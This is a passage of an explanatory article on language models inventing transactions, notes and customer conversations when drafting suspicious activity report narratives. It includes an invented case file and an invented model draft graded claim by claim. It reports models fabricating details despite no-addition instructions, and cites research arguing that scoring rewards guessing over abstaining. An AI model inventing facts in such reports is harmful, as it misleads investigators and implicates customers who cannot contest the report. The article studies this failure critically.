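# Fabricated details in financial crime reports drafted by language models

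## Suspicious activity reports and fabricated details

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a bank or other financial institution files with the authorities about activity it suspects is criminal. Most countries require such reports, though many call them suspicious transaction reports or suspicious matter reports. In the United States, they go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. US institutions filed about 4.8 million in 2025, according to a lawmakers' letter summarized by the law firm Orrick (2026), up from 2.75 million in 2019.

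Every suspicious activity report (SAR) contains a free-text narrative in which the institution explains who did what, when, where and how, and why it looks suspicious. Language models can quickly turn a bank's data on a case into a fluent narrative, but they sometimes add details that the data do not contain. In *Co-Investigator AI*, a paper about a drafting system of that name, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) reported that the models they tried invented interactions, transactions and notes, even when explicitly instructed to add nothing.

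### From alert to filed report

The fullest official description of how a SAR comes about is in FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice about the paperwork burden of the reporting rules. It has six stages:

1. The institution runs a monitoring system, which can be anything from manual review to fully automated software.
2. The system raises an alert, and staff decide whether it points to a real risk or is a false positive.
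3. If the alert survives, staff gather more information and turn it into a case.
4. A reviewer, or at some institutions a committee, decides whether the activity is reportable.
5. If the answer is no, staff write down why.
6. If the answer is yes, staff select supporting documents, complete the form, draft the narrative, file the report and store a copy.

Stage 3 produces the case file, which is all the data available to the writer of the narrative, such as transactions, customer records, alerts and notes. The investigator is the compliance employee who works the case and is responsible for the narrative. Real cases are less orderly than the list, and FinCEN acknowledges that filers sometimes go back for more information or write several versions of a narrative.

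Institutions close many cases without writing a narrative. A 2018 survey of 13 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that 42% of cases ended in a SAR. FinCEN applied that rate to every type of filer and estimated that institutions reviewed about 5.6 million cases in 2019 to produce 2.3 million first-time reports.

In this scheme, a model drafts the narrative at stage 6, after the decision to report. The people who made that decision looked at the case but may never see the draft. That leaves the investigator and a supervisor to check the draft before it goes to the authorities. The supervisor's job, as FinCEN describes it, includes checking "all or a sample of the filings" against their supporting documents. If the supervisor checks only a sample, some narratives are never compared with the records a second time.

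An institution has 30 calendar days to file a SAR after it first detects facts that may justify one. FinCEN (2025) restated this rule in answers to common questions issued jointly with the banking regulators. If the institution has not identified a suspect when it detects those facts, it may take another 30 days to find one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. Naik and colleagues note that in extremely urgent cases, such as suspected terrorist financing, the institution must file immediately and notify law enforcement directly. If the activity continues, the institution can follow an optional FinCEN schedule, in which each further report covers the next 90 days and is due within 120 days of the last one.

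Filed SARs go into a FinCEN database that many organizations read. FinCEN's *Supporting Statement*, a 2024 filing with the White House budget office, lists federal, state and local agencies that run criminal, regulatory and tax investigations, intelligence agencies working on terrorism, some self-regulatory organizations, and foreign authorities. These readers get the form, the narrative and perhaps an attached table of transactions. The rest of the case file stays with the institution, which must keep its records for five years. A detective who wants to check whether those records support a sentence in the narrative has to ask the institution.

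### What the narrative has to answer

Much of the SAR form is structured data: the subject's name, address and accounts, the dates, the reporting branch, a contact at the institution, and checkboxes for types of suspicious activity. The narrative has to explain this information, and Naik and colleagues say it must cover who, what, when, where and how. It also has to explain why the activity is suspicious. According to FinCEN, explaining this concisely is one of the things that make some SARs much harder to write than others.

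Most narratives are short. In 2019, about 44% ran to no more than 2,000 characters, or half a page, and another 39% fitted on one page. Length is a poor guide to effort, though. When FinCEN sampled reports from two of the largest filers outside banking, 94% of the longer narratives were long because they listed transactions that the filer seemed to have tracked automatically. So software was already copying records into SARs well before language models arrived.

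Naik and colleagues cite a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take 25 to 315 minutes. The range follows from the tables in FinCEN's 2020 notice, which give separate figures for each kind of report. The low end is for a follow-up report that a large filer submits in a batch, which takes 20 minutes to draft and file and 5 to store. The high end is for a complex first report that someone enters by hand, which takes 300 minutes to draft and file and 15 to store. Only 10,458 of the 2.75 million reports, or about 0.4%, are of this second kind. Dividing the total hours for drafting, filing and storage by the number of reports gives an average of roughly 49 minutes.

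These figures leave out most of the investigation. Adding case review and documentation of dropped cases brings the average to 1.98 hours per SAR, which still excludes stages 1 to 3. One commenter surveyed 15 of its member banks and reported 21.41 hours. FinCEN declined to adopt that number because the survey covered only banks with at least $100 billion in assets and did not break the work down in enough detail. Much of the gap is probably research that FinCEN does not count. If so, a faster draft saves only a modest part of the total time at a large bank, and any time spent correcting the draft reduces that saving.

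### Structuring, and an invented case

US institutions must file a currency transaction report when a person pays in, or takes out, more than $10,000 in cash over one business day. Breaking up cash to avoid that report is called structuring, and it is itself illegal. Under FinCEN's definition, structuring can involve one or more cash transactions, in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report.

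A bank must file a SAR on deposits just under $10,000 only if they total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid the cash report.

The cash-reporting threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, a figure that dates from 1970. Members of Congress were pressing FinCEN's director to raise it, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML* (21 July 2026). Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) describes one local exception, an order requiring certain money services businesses in eight counties near the Mexican border to report cash transactions from $1,000. The order does not apply to banks.

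The following case is invented, as are the bank and the customer. The case file contains these entries:

| Date or field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 6 July 2026 | Cash deposit, $9,400 |
| 8 July 2026 | Cash deposit, $9,200 |
| 10 July 2026 | Cash deposit, $9,700 |
| 14 July 2026 | Cash deposit, $8,900 |
| 17 July 2026 | Cash deposit, $9,600 |
| 18 July 2026 | Outgoing wire, $46,000 |
| Branch | (empty) |
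| Customer contact | (empty) |

The five deposits total $46,800. Each is below the threshold and falls on a different business day, so none triggers a cash report, though any two on the same day would have. The wire then takes out all but $800. An investigator could reasonably suspect structuring, and if the bank detects the pattern on 20 July, it has until 19 August to file a suspicious activity report.

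The case file covers "who", "what" and "when" well. It doesn't show where the customer paid in the cash, and it has little on "how", since the entries don't distinguish deposits at a teller's window from deposits at a machine. It contains no explanation from the customer and no record that anyone asked him for one.

### How a language model writes the draft

Computer scientists call the general task data-to-text generation. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) define it as taking a prompt and structured input and producing fluent text that faithfully reflects the facts in the input and follows the instructions in the prompt. They use inputs such as weather data, ice hockey games and phone specifications, none of which involve financial crime, but drafting a SAR narrative fits the same definition.

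In the simplest setup, drafting works like this:

1. Software assembles the prompt, a single long text. It contains a request for a SAR narrative, the case file, perhaps a template, and often a no-addition instruction, meaning a line that tells the model to use only the supplied data and add nothing.
2. The model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.
3. For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that this token comes next, given everything so far.
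4. The program picks one token, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted towards the likely ones, and adds it to the end of the text.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model produces a token that marks the end of the draft.

The case file affects the draft only through the probabilities in step 3. With the table above in the prompt, "$9,400" is a very probable continuation of "on 6 July 2026 the customer deposited", and the model usually writes it. But this basic loop never looks the figure up, and a reader can't tell from the finished text whether the model copied an amount or made it up. The model also continues from its own earlier output, so once a draft contains "a teller noted that", the model is likely to add something that tellers typically note.

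More elaborate systems put further steps around this loop, such as calculations in ordinary code before drafting or a check afterwards.

### Twelve claims

Suppose a model receives the invented case file, along with a no-addition instruction, and produces this (also invented) draft:

> The customer deposited $9,400 in cash on 6 July 2026, $9,200 on 8 July, $9,700 on 10 July, $8,900 on 14 July and $9,600 on 17 July. Each of these five deposits was below $10,000, and together they totaled $48,600. The customer deposited a further $9,300 in cash on 15 July. A teller's note records that he visited the branch in person. He stated that the cash came from the sale of a car. On 18 July, one day after the last deposit, he sent a wire of $46,000. This activity is consistent with structuring.

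The draft reads like a competent narrative. To verify it, a checker has to break it into claims. A claim is the smallest statement that can be verified on its own, such as one deposit with its date and amount. The draft has twelve claims, not counting the last sentence, which is an inference.

| | Claim in the draft | What the case file contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,400 in cash on 6 July | The same entry | Supported |
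| 2 | $9,200 in cash on 8 July | The same entry | Supported |
| 3 | $9,700 in cash on 10 July | The same entry | Supported |
| 4 | $8,900 in cash on 14 July | The same entry | Supported |
| 5 | $9,600 in cash on 17 July | The same entry | Supported |
| 6 | Each of these deposits was below $10,000 | Five amounts, the largest $9,700 | Supported |
| 7 | The five deposits totaled $48,600 | Five amounts that add up to $46,800 | Contradiction |
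| 8 | A further $9,300 in cash on 15 July | No such entry | Fabricated detail |
| 9 | A teller's note of a visit to the branch | No note; branch field empty | Fabricated detail |
| 10 | The customer said he had sold a car | Contact field empty | Fabricated detail |
| 11 | A wire of $46,000 on 18 July | The same entry | Supported |
| 12 | The wire left one day after the deposit of 17 July | Entries for 17 and 18 July | Supported |

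The case file supports eight claims. Claims 6 and 12 are not stated explicitly, but they count as supported because anyone can derive them by comparing numbers or dates in the entries.

Claim 7 is a contradiction. It conflicts with the case file because two digits are swapped. Claims 8, 9 and 10 are fabricated details, which are specific claims that the case file does not support. They match the three kinds of invention that Naik and colleagues describe: a transaction, a note and an interaction.

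Graders can disagree about whether an error is a contradiction or a fabrication. A strict grader might call the sixth deposit a contradiction because a complete list of transactions implies there were no others. Here it counts as fabricated because no entry in the file conflicts with it. Studies that draw the line elsewhere will report different rates for the same drafts. Claims 9 and 10 fill the two empty fields, but claim 8 does not fill any visible gap.

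Faithfulness is the degree to which a case file supports the claims in a draft, whether or not those claims are true. If the customer really had sold a car, claim 10 would still be a fabricated detail, because the model received no information about the sale and the bank would be reporting a conversation that it has no record of. Conversely, if the bank's system had logged the first deposit wrongly, a faithful draft would repeat the mistake. Faithfulness is a narrower standard than truth, but it is the one that a checker can apply using the case file.

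A draft can also go wrong by omission. If the model had listed the five deposits correctly and stopped there, every claim would have support, but the reader would never learn about the wire. A model can lower its error count by writing less, so Song and colleagues measure coverage of the input separately from errors. To find the errors, they use two LLM judges, which are language models that grade or check text written by a language model, and compare the results with human annotation.

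The final sentence, "This activity is consistent with structuring," is a legitimate inference, though a crude checker might flag it because the word "structuring" does not appear in the case file. Drawing that inference is close to the whole purpose of the narrative. The supporting facts are in the file (five deposits just under the threshold within twelve days, then a wire for nearly the whole amount), a reader can follow the step from those facts to the conclusion, and the wording does not go beyond them. "The customer split the cash to avoid a report" would go further, because it states his purpose as a fact. The legal definition of structuring depends on purpose, which the file does not establish. Many actual sentences will fall between these two, and reasonable graders will disagree about them.

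### Why the errors matter in a SAR

Unlike the subjects of most documents, the subject of a SAR can't eventually read it and object to invented details, because US law prohibits the institution from disclosing the report or anything that would reveal that it exists. FinCEN and four banking regulators explain in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage institutions from reporting, and even endanger the people who file. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Regulators Clarify* (2026) that a subject who finds out may destroy evidence, move funds or flee. These are good reasons for secrecy, but it also keeps the report from the person best placed to spot a false statement about himself.

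Despite the secrecy, a bank may discuss the underlying transactions with the customer and ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of his funds, according to FinCEN, so long as it does not reveal the SAR. An investigator on the invented case could have phoned the customer and asked where the $46,800 came from. Claim 10 therefore looks normal, since real case files contain answers to that question. Such conversations are also unlikely to expose a fabricated detail, because bank staff ask about the entries in their records, and the sixth deposit is not among them.

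Once the report is filed, law enforcement may act on it, and each of the four errors would mislead a police officer differently. The wrong total is the least serious, because the draft lists the five amounts and anyone who adds them up will find the mistake without needing the case file. The sixth deposit is worse because it raises the cash to $56,100 and would have an officer looking for $9,300 that never existed. Had the model dated it 14 July, the draft would also have implied that $18,200 in cash was deposited on a single day and that the bank had failed to file a required cash report. The teller's note would lead an officer to question a witness who has no information.

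The fabricated car sale could do the most harm. A reader who believes it might drop a case that deserved attention. If the reader checks and finds no record of a sale, they will seem to have proof that the customer lied to his bank about the source of the money. The customer never told the bank he had sold a car, and he has no way of learning that a report attributes that claim to him.

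## What trials of AI-drafted reports found

A team at Hummingbird, which sells compliance software, and the team that built Co-Investigator AI have each published an account of asking a language model to write a SAR narrative directly from case data. In both trials, the model invented details even when told not to add any, and the team then built a more elaborate system.

### Hummingbird's experiment

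In *Our Explorations with AI Narrative Generation*, Reiss, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, describes its attempt to draft narratives with ChatGPT. The post is undated, but its screenshots are from December 2023, and he doesn't name the model version. The team used demonstration cases with made-up data and had a working tool within hours.

The narratives looked reasonable, but when the team compared them with the data, they found that ChatGPT had fabricated dealings between the customer and the institution, as well as contact with law enforcement. It also described in-person visits to a bank branch, although the data contained no branch information. The teller's note in the invented draft above follows the same pattern.

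The team then tried three remedies in turn:

1. They added a no-addition instruction. Reiss reports that it had "little to no effect".
2. They gave ChatGPT more to work with. They put more information into the cases and added a box where an investigator could type insights that did not fit the structured fields. The inventions continued, and a new problem appeared: differently worded notes from the investigator produced significantly different narratives.
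3. They supplied an example narrative from an earlier, similar case. Inventions became "practically nonexistent". ChatGPT in effect turned the old text into a template and filled it with details of the new case.

The third result is the most encouraging in the post, but Reiss doesn't say whether the instruction and the extra data stayed in place when the team added the example, so the example may have worked only in combination with them. In his summary, he claims success with a template only for simple cases. He writes that the model quickly starts inventing things when there are several subjects, several types of crime and a lot of information. An example from a real case would also put another customer's details into the prompt, and Reiss doesn't report whether any details from the old case turned up in the new narrative.

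He adds that if an institution already has a good template, ordinary software that fills in the blanks saves about as much time as a language model, and its drafts need somewhat less checking.

### The 1% argument

Hummingbird decided against drafting with ChatGPT even after the example narrative had worked. Reiss quotes one of his engineers, who argued that a model with 99% accuracy would still leave 1% of doubt, so investigators would have to verify everything in each draft. Reiss concludes that this checking would take longer than writing the narrative by hand.

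The engineer didn't say whether the 99% refers to narratives or claims. If 99% of narratives are free of errors, one in every hundred contains an error. If 99% of claims are correct and errors are independent, a draft with twelve claims has an 11% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹²), and a draft with a hundred claims has a 63% chance. The argument holds either way, because it depends on the investigator not knowing where the error is. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten wouldn't shorten the check unless the institution accepted the remaining errors.

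The claim about time is the weaker step. Reiss gives no timings, and checking the twelve claims in the invented draft against a table of eight rows would take a few minutes. Checking would take longer in a case with hundreds of transactions. It would also take longer for a claim about a conversation, because the investigator has to look everywhere a record might be to establish that the case file contains none.

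Human drafts also contain errors, and Naik and colleagues list omissions and misinterpretations among the faults of manual narratives. Institutions don't recheck every detail of those drafts, but this seems only partly to weaken the case for rechecking every detail of AI drafts. An investigator may well miscopy an amount but is unlikely to recount a phone call that nobody made, so a reviewer who knows the usual human mistakes has some idea of where to look.

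### From author to editor, and back to author

Hummingbird responded by swapping the roles, so that the investigator would write the narrative and the model would review it. Early prototypes checked the subjects named in the narrative, compared the activity with the stated category of crime, and looked for phrases that compliance teams try to avoid. The model's mistakes do less harm in this arrangement, because a false alarm takes the investigator only a moment to dismiss and an error the model misses was already in the narrative.

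Reiss, who was preparing to sell the editor, calls the early results "incredibly promising" but gives no figures. The negative part of his account is fairly credible, because a vendor has little to gain from publicizing the failure of its own drafting tool. He also says compliance leaders, in a survey and in conversation, rated narrative writing among the least valuable tasks to automate.

Hummingbird soon returned to drafting. In *Using AI to Generate SAR Narratives*, an undated post probably from 2024, Zhang describes a new design by the company's data team. Software now prepares the case data before the model receives it, and separate sub-models handle complex parts such as transactions. The draft cites the case data, and further prompts make the model check its own statements. A validation tool then compares names, places, payment methods and other data points in the draft with the case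 data.

The tools are meant to produce a first draft that is 80% complete for the investigator to finish. Zhang, a senior machine learning engineer at the company, writes that customers routinely spend 30 minutes or more on a narrative and expects the tools to save much of that time.

To calibrate the system, Hummingbird's in-house investigators analyzed a large number of narratives and marked what made each one effective. This work could have produced an error rate, but Zhang doesn't publish one or name the model. Zhang writes that the team designed the generation step to use only information from the case. The earlier instruction to ChatGPT asked for the same restriction and failed, and Zhang doesn't explain how the new system enforces it. Without a repeat of the original test, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new design.

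### Co-Investigator AI before the agents

Naik and colleagues also started with the simple method of giving raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asking for a narrative. On clean, highly structured cases, the drafts were coherent and followed the expected format. Quality fell sharply on cases with several subjects, overlapping types of crime and long transaction histories, and they report the invented interactions, transactions and notes in these cases. Checking and correcting the drafts took up all the time that drafting had saved.

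Each of these findings has a counterpart in Reiss's post, which Naik and colleagues do not cite, so the two teams may have found the same problem independently. That would make the finding more convincing, but the agreement is hard to weigh because neither team says how many cases it tried, how many drafts it read or how many errors it found. Neither published its prompts, so readers cannot judge how carefully the instruction not to add information was written. Neither compared the model's drafts with investigators' narratives on the same cases. The Co-Investigator paper also uses the failure of direct prompting to justify building a new system, so its team had little incentive to search for a prompt that worked.

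The two accounts show that language models can fabricate details even when instructed not to add any, but they can't show how often this happens. The models are also old. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Claude 3 in early 2024.

### The multi-agent system

Co-Investigator AI divides the work among "agents", which are programs with one narrow job each, many of them built around a language model. A case passes through it roughly like this:

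1. Software turns alerts, transactions and customer records into structured summaries.
2. A privacy filter masks sensitive details before any text goes to an outside language model.
3. Conventional machine learning models estimate which types of crime the case involves and attach a confidence score to each.
4. A planning agent starts the specialists that the case needs, for example one for unusual payment volumes and one for high-risk countries. Another agent can fetch news reports and sanctions lists.
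5. A narrative agent writes the draft from these findings, setting out its reasoning in steps.
6. A validation agent checks the draft and passes problems on for the investigator to review.
7. The investigator edits the draft, and the system stores the corrections for use in later ones.

The system also keeps a memory of earlier SAR narratives, which might help for the same reason Hummingbird's example did. Naik and colleagues don't test the memory's effect separately.

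When the work is divided, the narrative agent drafts from the specialists' conclusions as well as the records. If a specialist reports a pattern that isn't there, the draft can contain that error even when the narrative agent repeats its input accurately. Any news story the system fetches also becomes part of the case file, so someone has to check that it concerns the right person.

The validation agent combines an LLM judge, which assesses whether the draft is coherent, with fixed rules. The rules check the draft against the specialists' findings, and check its amounts, date ranges, jurisdictions and customer identities against the original data. In the invented draft above, rules like these should catch the sixth deposit, because no entry has that date and amount. The car sale is harder to catch because it has no amount or date to look up. The LLM judge might still notice it, but Naik and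 colleagues report no figures on what the agent catches or misses.

### What the six investigators rated

Six experienced investigators from a large financial technology company rated the system's drafts on a scale of 1 to 5. The drafts averaged 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency gains. The specialist components mostly scored higher, up to 5.00 for detecting unusual locations, although the analysis of financial transactions scored 3.50.

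Naik and colleagues convert these scores into percentages by dividing by five, which gives 70% and 61%. Their conclusion then describes the drafts as "70% complete on average" and reports a time saving of around 61%, although nobody timed the work. The 61% comes from an opinion score of 3.06 out of 5, on a scale that starts at 1 and has its midpoint at 3. If the lowest possible rating counts as 0%, efficiency comes to about 52% and completeness to 63%, but neither figure measures minutes saved or facts missing.

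Fabricated details could go unnoticed in these ratings. The investigators judged accuracy by how well a draft "captured and structured key SAR elements", so the invented draft with the car sale would rate well because it includes all five deposits and the wire. Naik and colleagues also don't say how many drafts the six people read, and the investigators did not rate drafts from direct prompting for comparison. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the agents reduced fabrication, which they were built to do.

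Before release, the team also ran an automatic evaluation, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge to compare drafts with narratives written by investigators. Naik and colleagues describe the scores as consistently high but do not report them.

In a follow-up paper, *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (anti-money laundering), three members of the team describe how to run open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen efficiently for compliance work (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026). Using synthetic transaction data, they raised throughput on one task from about 630 requests an hour to 3,600. They write that an unsupported output amounts to a failure in regulated work, but their benchmark counts a response as successful if it has the right format and passes checks such as having no empty or duplicate labels. They propose a panel of LLM judges to assess quality before release but give no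 fabrication rate.

### Where the 20–30% figure comes from

The Co-Investigator paper gives one figure for hallucination, the usual name for invented or false output. Naik and colleagues write that their experience fits documented rates "frequently exceeding 20–30%" in text from language models. They cite *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) for those rates.

That paper contains no such figure. It is a theoretical work whose main result is that any language model must give wrong answers to some computable problem. Its experiments are small demonstrations on strings of letters. In one, the researchers asked models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. Two versions of GPT-4 managed this up to length six and failed at length seven, where the complete list has 128 entries. In another, they asked models to work out an ordering from examples,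 and all five models failed. They scored each task as pass or fail, with at least one success in three attempts counting as a pass. This design could not produce a rate for ordinary prose. Xu and colleagues list how to quantify the risk of hallucination in real-world problems as an open question.

The cited source therefore doesn't support the figure, which shouldn't be used as an estimate for SARs. Even with a sound source, the figure would be hard to interpret because it has no stated denominator. In the invented draft, 25% of the claims are fabricated details, but the share of drafts with at least one fabricated detail would be 100%.

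### A false Europol flag

Unlike both SAR accounts, a cryptocurrency study includes an example of a fabricated detail alongside a description of the input. *UniDetect* (Miao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects fraudulent accounts on blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers. A language model summarizes an account's transactions, and a second program uses the summary to help classify the account. Writing these summaries is much like drafting a SAR, since both tasks turn transaction records into a short narrative, but no authority receives the summaries.

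Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, wrote that one real Ethereum account had made 3,742 transactions with 81 addresses over about nine years. It also wrote that the transactions occurred mainly "during European business hours" and that a 2022 Europol report on cryptocurrency had flagged the account.

Miao and colleagues treat both statements as errors, but the claim about a Europol flag is worse. The records include the time of each transaction, so a model could in principle work out that most of them fell within the European working day, though it had no grounds for suggesting that this reveals something about the owner. Nothing in the data supports the Europol flag. Miao and colleagues removed account identifiers from the input to stop the model from using anything it had learned about known accounts, so even if it had memorized a genuine Europol report, it could not have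 connected that report to this account. An investigator who read such a sentence in a SAR would take it to mean that the police already suspected the customer.

The prompt in this example didn't include an instruction not to add details, so the example doesn't test whether one would work. The prompt called for a "professional, engaging, and cohesive narrative" with comments on the timing of transactions, and these requirements may have encouraged the model to embellish.

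Miao and colleagues present the case to show that their system can clean up such summaries. Two further agents separate the content that helps to identify fraud from the rest of each summary, which is discarded. Both errors were in the discarded part. However, the agents are rewarded for splits that improve the classification of accounts, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a sentence matches the transactions. A true but uninformative statement is therefore also discarded, and an invented statement that helps the classifier could be kept. A single case chosen by the system's designers can't show how often invented statements are kept.

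### Later trials of report drafting

Banks have since tested drafting in a "sandbox" for trying out generative AI, run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks. The Hong Kong Government's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2024) lists ten banks, including HSBC, Citibank and Standard Chartered, and names suspicious transaction reporting as one of the uses. The technology partners included Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, which both develop their own language models.

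According to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*, the trials cut the time needed to prepare a suspicious transaction report by 30% to 80%. In its report on the first group of banks, HKMA (2025) adds that participants worked on hallucination and verified several practical ways to reduce it. Because the trials involved real institutions, the time saving deserves more weight than an opinion score. But its value depends on whether the measured time included an investigator's check of the draft, and it doesn't show how many details in the text were fabricated.

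*Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a Danish project to build a prototype that handles a case from first alert to finished report. The researchers worked with a startup, used OpenAI's agent toolkit, and tested the prototype on about 816,000 trades from OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. Their cost estimate, based on GPT-4.1-mini, does not include checking the reports. In the sample output printed in the paper, the system describes two accounts that repeatedly traded the same kind of item back and forth for $60 to $65, and suggests that the trades were a sham.

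The prototype drafts a report in under a minute. Axelsen and colleagues compare this with FinCEN's average of 1.98 hours per SAR and suggest that the effort could fall by more than 98%, even with human oversight. A cut that large would leave less than two and a half minutes for both drafting and human review, too little time for almost anyone to check a narrative claim by claim. Compliance specialists reviewed sample outputs against the Danish authority's template for a good report, and correctness was one of the criteria, but Axelsen and colleagues don't report how many statements were unsupported.

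The trial that comes closest to rating faithfulness also concerns cryptocurrency. According to *FlowShield* (2026), three blockchain security experts each rated 50 randomly chosen reports on a scale of 1 to 10. The reports averaged above 8.5 on whether they matched the underlying flow of funds, which was one of the criteria. This is better evidence than a completeness score, because an invented transfer ought to lower it. But a rare, serious error would barely change the average. If an invented transfer lowered one report's score from 9 to 1, the average for all 50 would drop by only 0.16.

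Like *FlowShield*, other papers often give no count of fabricated details. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review that includes Co-Investigator AI, concludes that evaluations of such systems need to cover how faithful the output is to the evidence and the risk that people trust it too readily.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) covers an earlier stage of the process, in which a model sorts alerts and must cite evidence for its reasoning. In tests on synthetic data, the citations scored 0.98 for validity but 0.88 for evidence support. If these scores are shares of citations and statements, almost every citation pointed to something real, but about one statement in eight lacked adequate support. A SAR narrative with the same flaw would be awkward to review, because a reader who sees a genuine citation may not check whether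 it supports the sentence.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. The work used a real institution's data. A conventional model flags an account, a standard method called SHAP scores how much each feature of the account contributed to the decision, and a language model turns those scores into a narrative. Despite constraints in the prompt and periodic human review, the narratives occasionally contained plausible statements that subtly misrepresented the scores. The paper gives no rate for these errors, and they are milder than an invented branch visit, but they suggest that the problem had not disappeared by mid-2026, at least in this system.

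Ordinary software can also produce false statements in these reports. The system in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) drafts parts of SAR narratives from a fixed template, which assumed that every alert rested on particular payments. When an alert rested only on a summary statistic, the template produced the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The paper classes this as a report asserting evidence that did not exist. The zero gives a reader a good chance of noticing the error, whereas ChatGPT's fabricated branch visits read like any other sentence. The developers made a simple fix, adding a separate wording for alerts without identified payments, which states that the indicator does not by itself identify conduct to report.

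## The view that training leads models to fill gaps

The developers of that template could find and replace the faulty wording, but nobody can fix ChatGPT's fabricated branch visits that way because nobody wrote a rule that produces them. One view is that they result from how language models are trained. A model first learns to continue a text as similar texts usually continue, and later training rewards full and confident answers. If this view is right, a model given a case file with gaps will tend to fill them, and a bank should expect fabricated details unless another part of the process stops them.

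Several arguments support this view, and some are much stronger than others. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks other than drafting financial crime reports.

### What such narratives usually contain

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjust the model to give more probability to the token that follows. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false, or indicates whether a record supports it.

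Accounts of suspicious cash deposits often mention a branch, a teller or a call to the customer. Once a draft of the July 2026 case has listed the five deposits, a sentence about the customer's explanation is therefore likely to follow. It may stay likely even though the contact field is empty, because that field is one short entry in the prompt and the pattern comes from a great deal of training text. Real SARs are confidential, so models have probably learned to write them from published samples, course material and court papers, which tend to describe complete cases in which somebody did phone the customer.

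This view fits the details ChatGPT invented in Hummingbird's trial, which were all stock elements of a SAR. It may also explain why an example narrative helped so much, since an example gives the model a closer pattern to follow than SARs in general do.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn a similar idea into mathematics. They suppose that a prompt activates two competing paths, one that respects the decisive fact in the prompt and one that follows a familiar association. Under their assumptions, the odds in favor of the familiar but wrong answer are at least roughly:

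(frequency of the familiar pairing ÷ frequency of the correct pairing) × (confidence of the familiar path ÷ confidence of the correct path)

These frequencies come from the pretraining text. In one example, the prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Einstein and Fermi as the choices. The description rules out Einstein, but "special relativity" occurs so often with his name that a model may pick him anyway.

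Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists and chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. The models made many of these errors even though they gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. On 500 questions about everyday choices, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

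The theorem is weaker than it looks, because Hu and colleagues assume that once the prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of the prompt does not change their relative plausibility. That comes close to assuming the conclusion. They accept that the assumption can fail when a model has seen both cues together in training and learned which one matters. In their results, even the worst configuration followed the prompt most of the time. Drafting also doesn't force a model to choose between candidates, since it can write up the July deposits without mentioning the phone call.

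### Why a guess beats a blank

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers. Half of the argument is about pretraining, and the other half is about how developers score models afterwards.

The first half links writing to classifying. Imagine a stack of statements, half of them valid and half drawn at random from the plausible errors. A classifier has to label each one. Any language model can do this job if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

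error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares how often the model and its training distribution produce statements above the threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. So a pretrained model that cannot tell valid statements from errors will also write errors.

For example, if a person's birthday is not in the training text, a model that always names a date can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model, used as a classifier, rejects every date, including the correct one. Half the stack is valid, so the misclassification rate is 1/2, and δ is zero because no date passes the threshold. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

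Models also tend to get facts wrong when those facts appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By contrast, models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows regular patterns.

Later training is supposed to remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it only partly succeeds because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess with a chance of success has a higher expected score than a blank. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

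Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error and to state this rule in the question. A guess then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 give penalties of 1 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip.)

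OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below show the results, in points per 100 questions, of applying the penalties to its figures.

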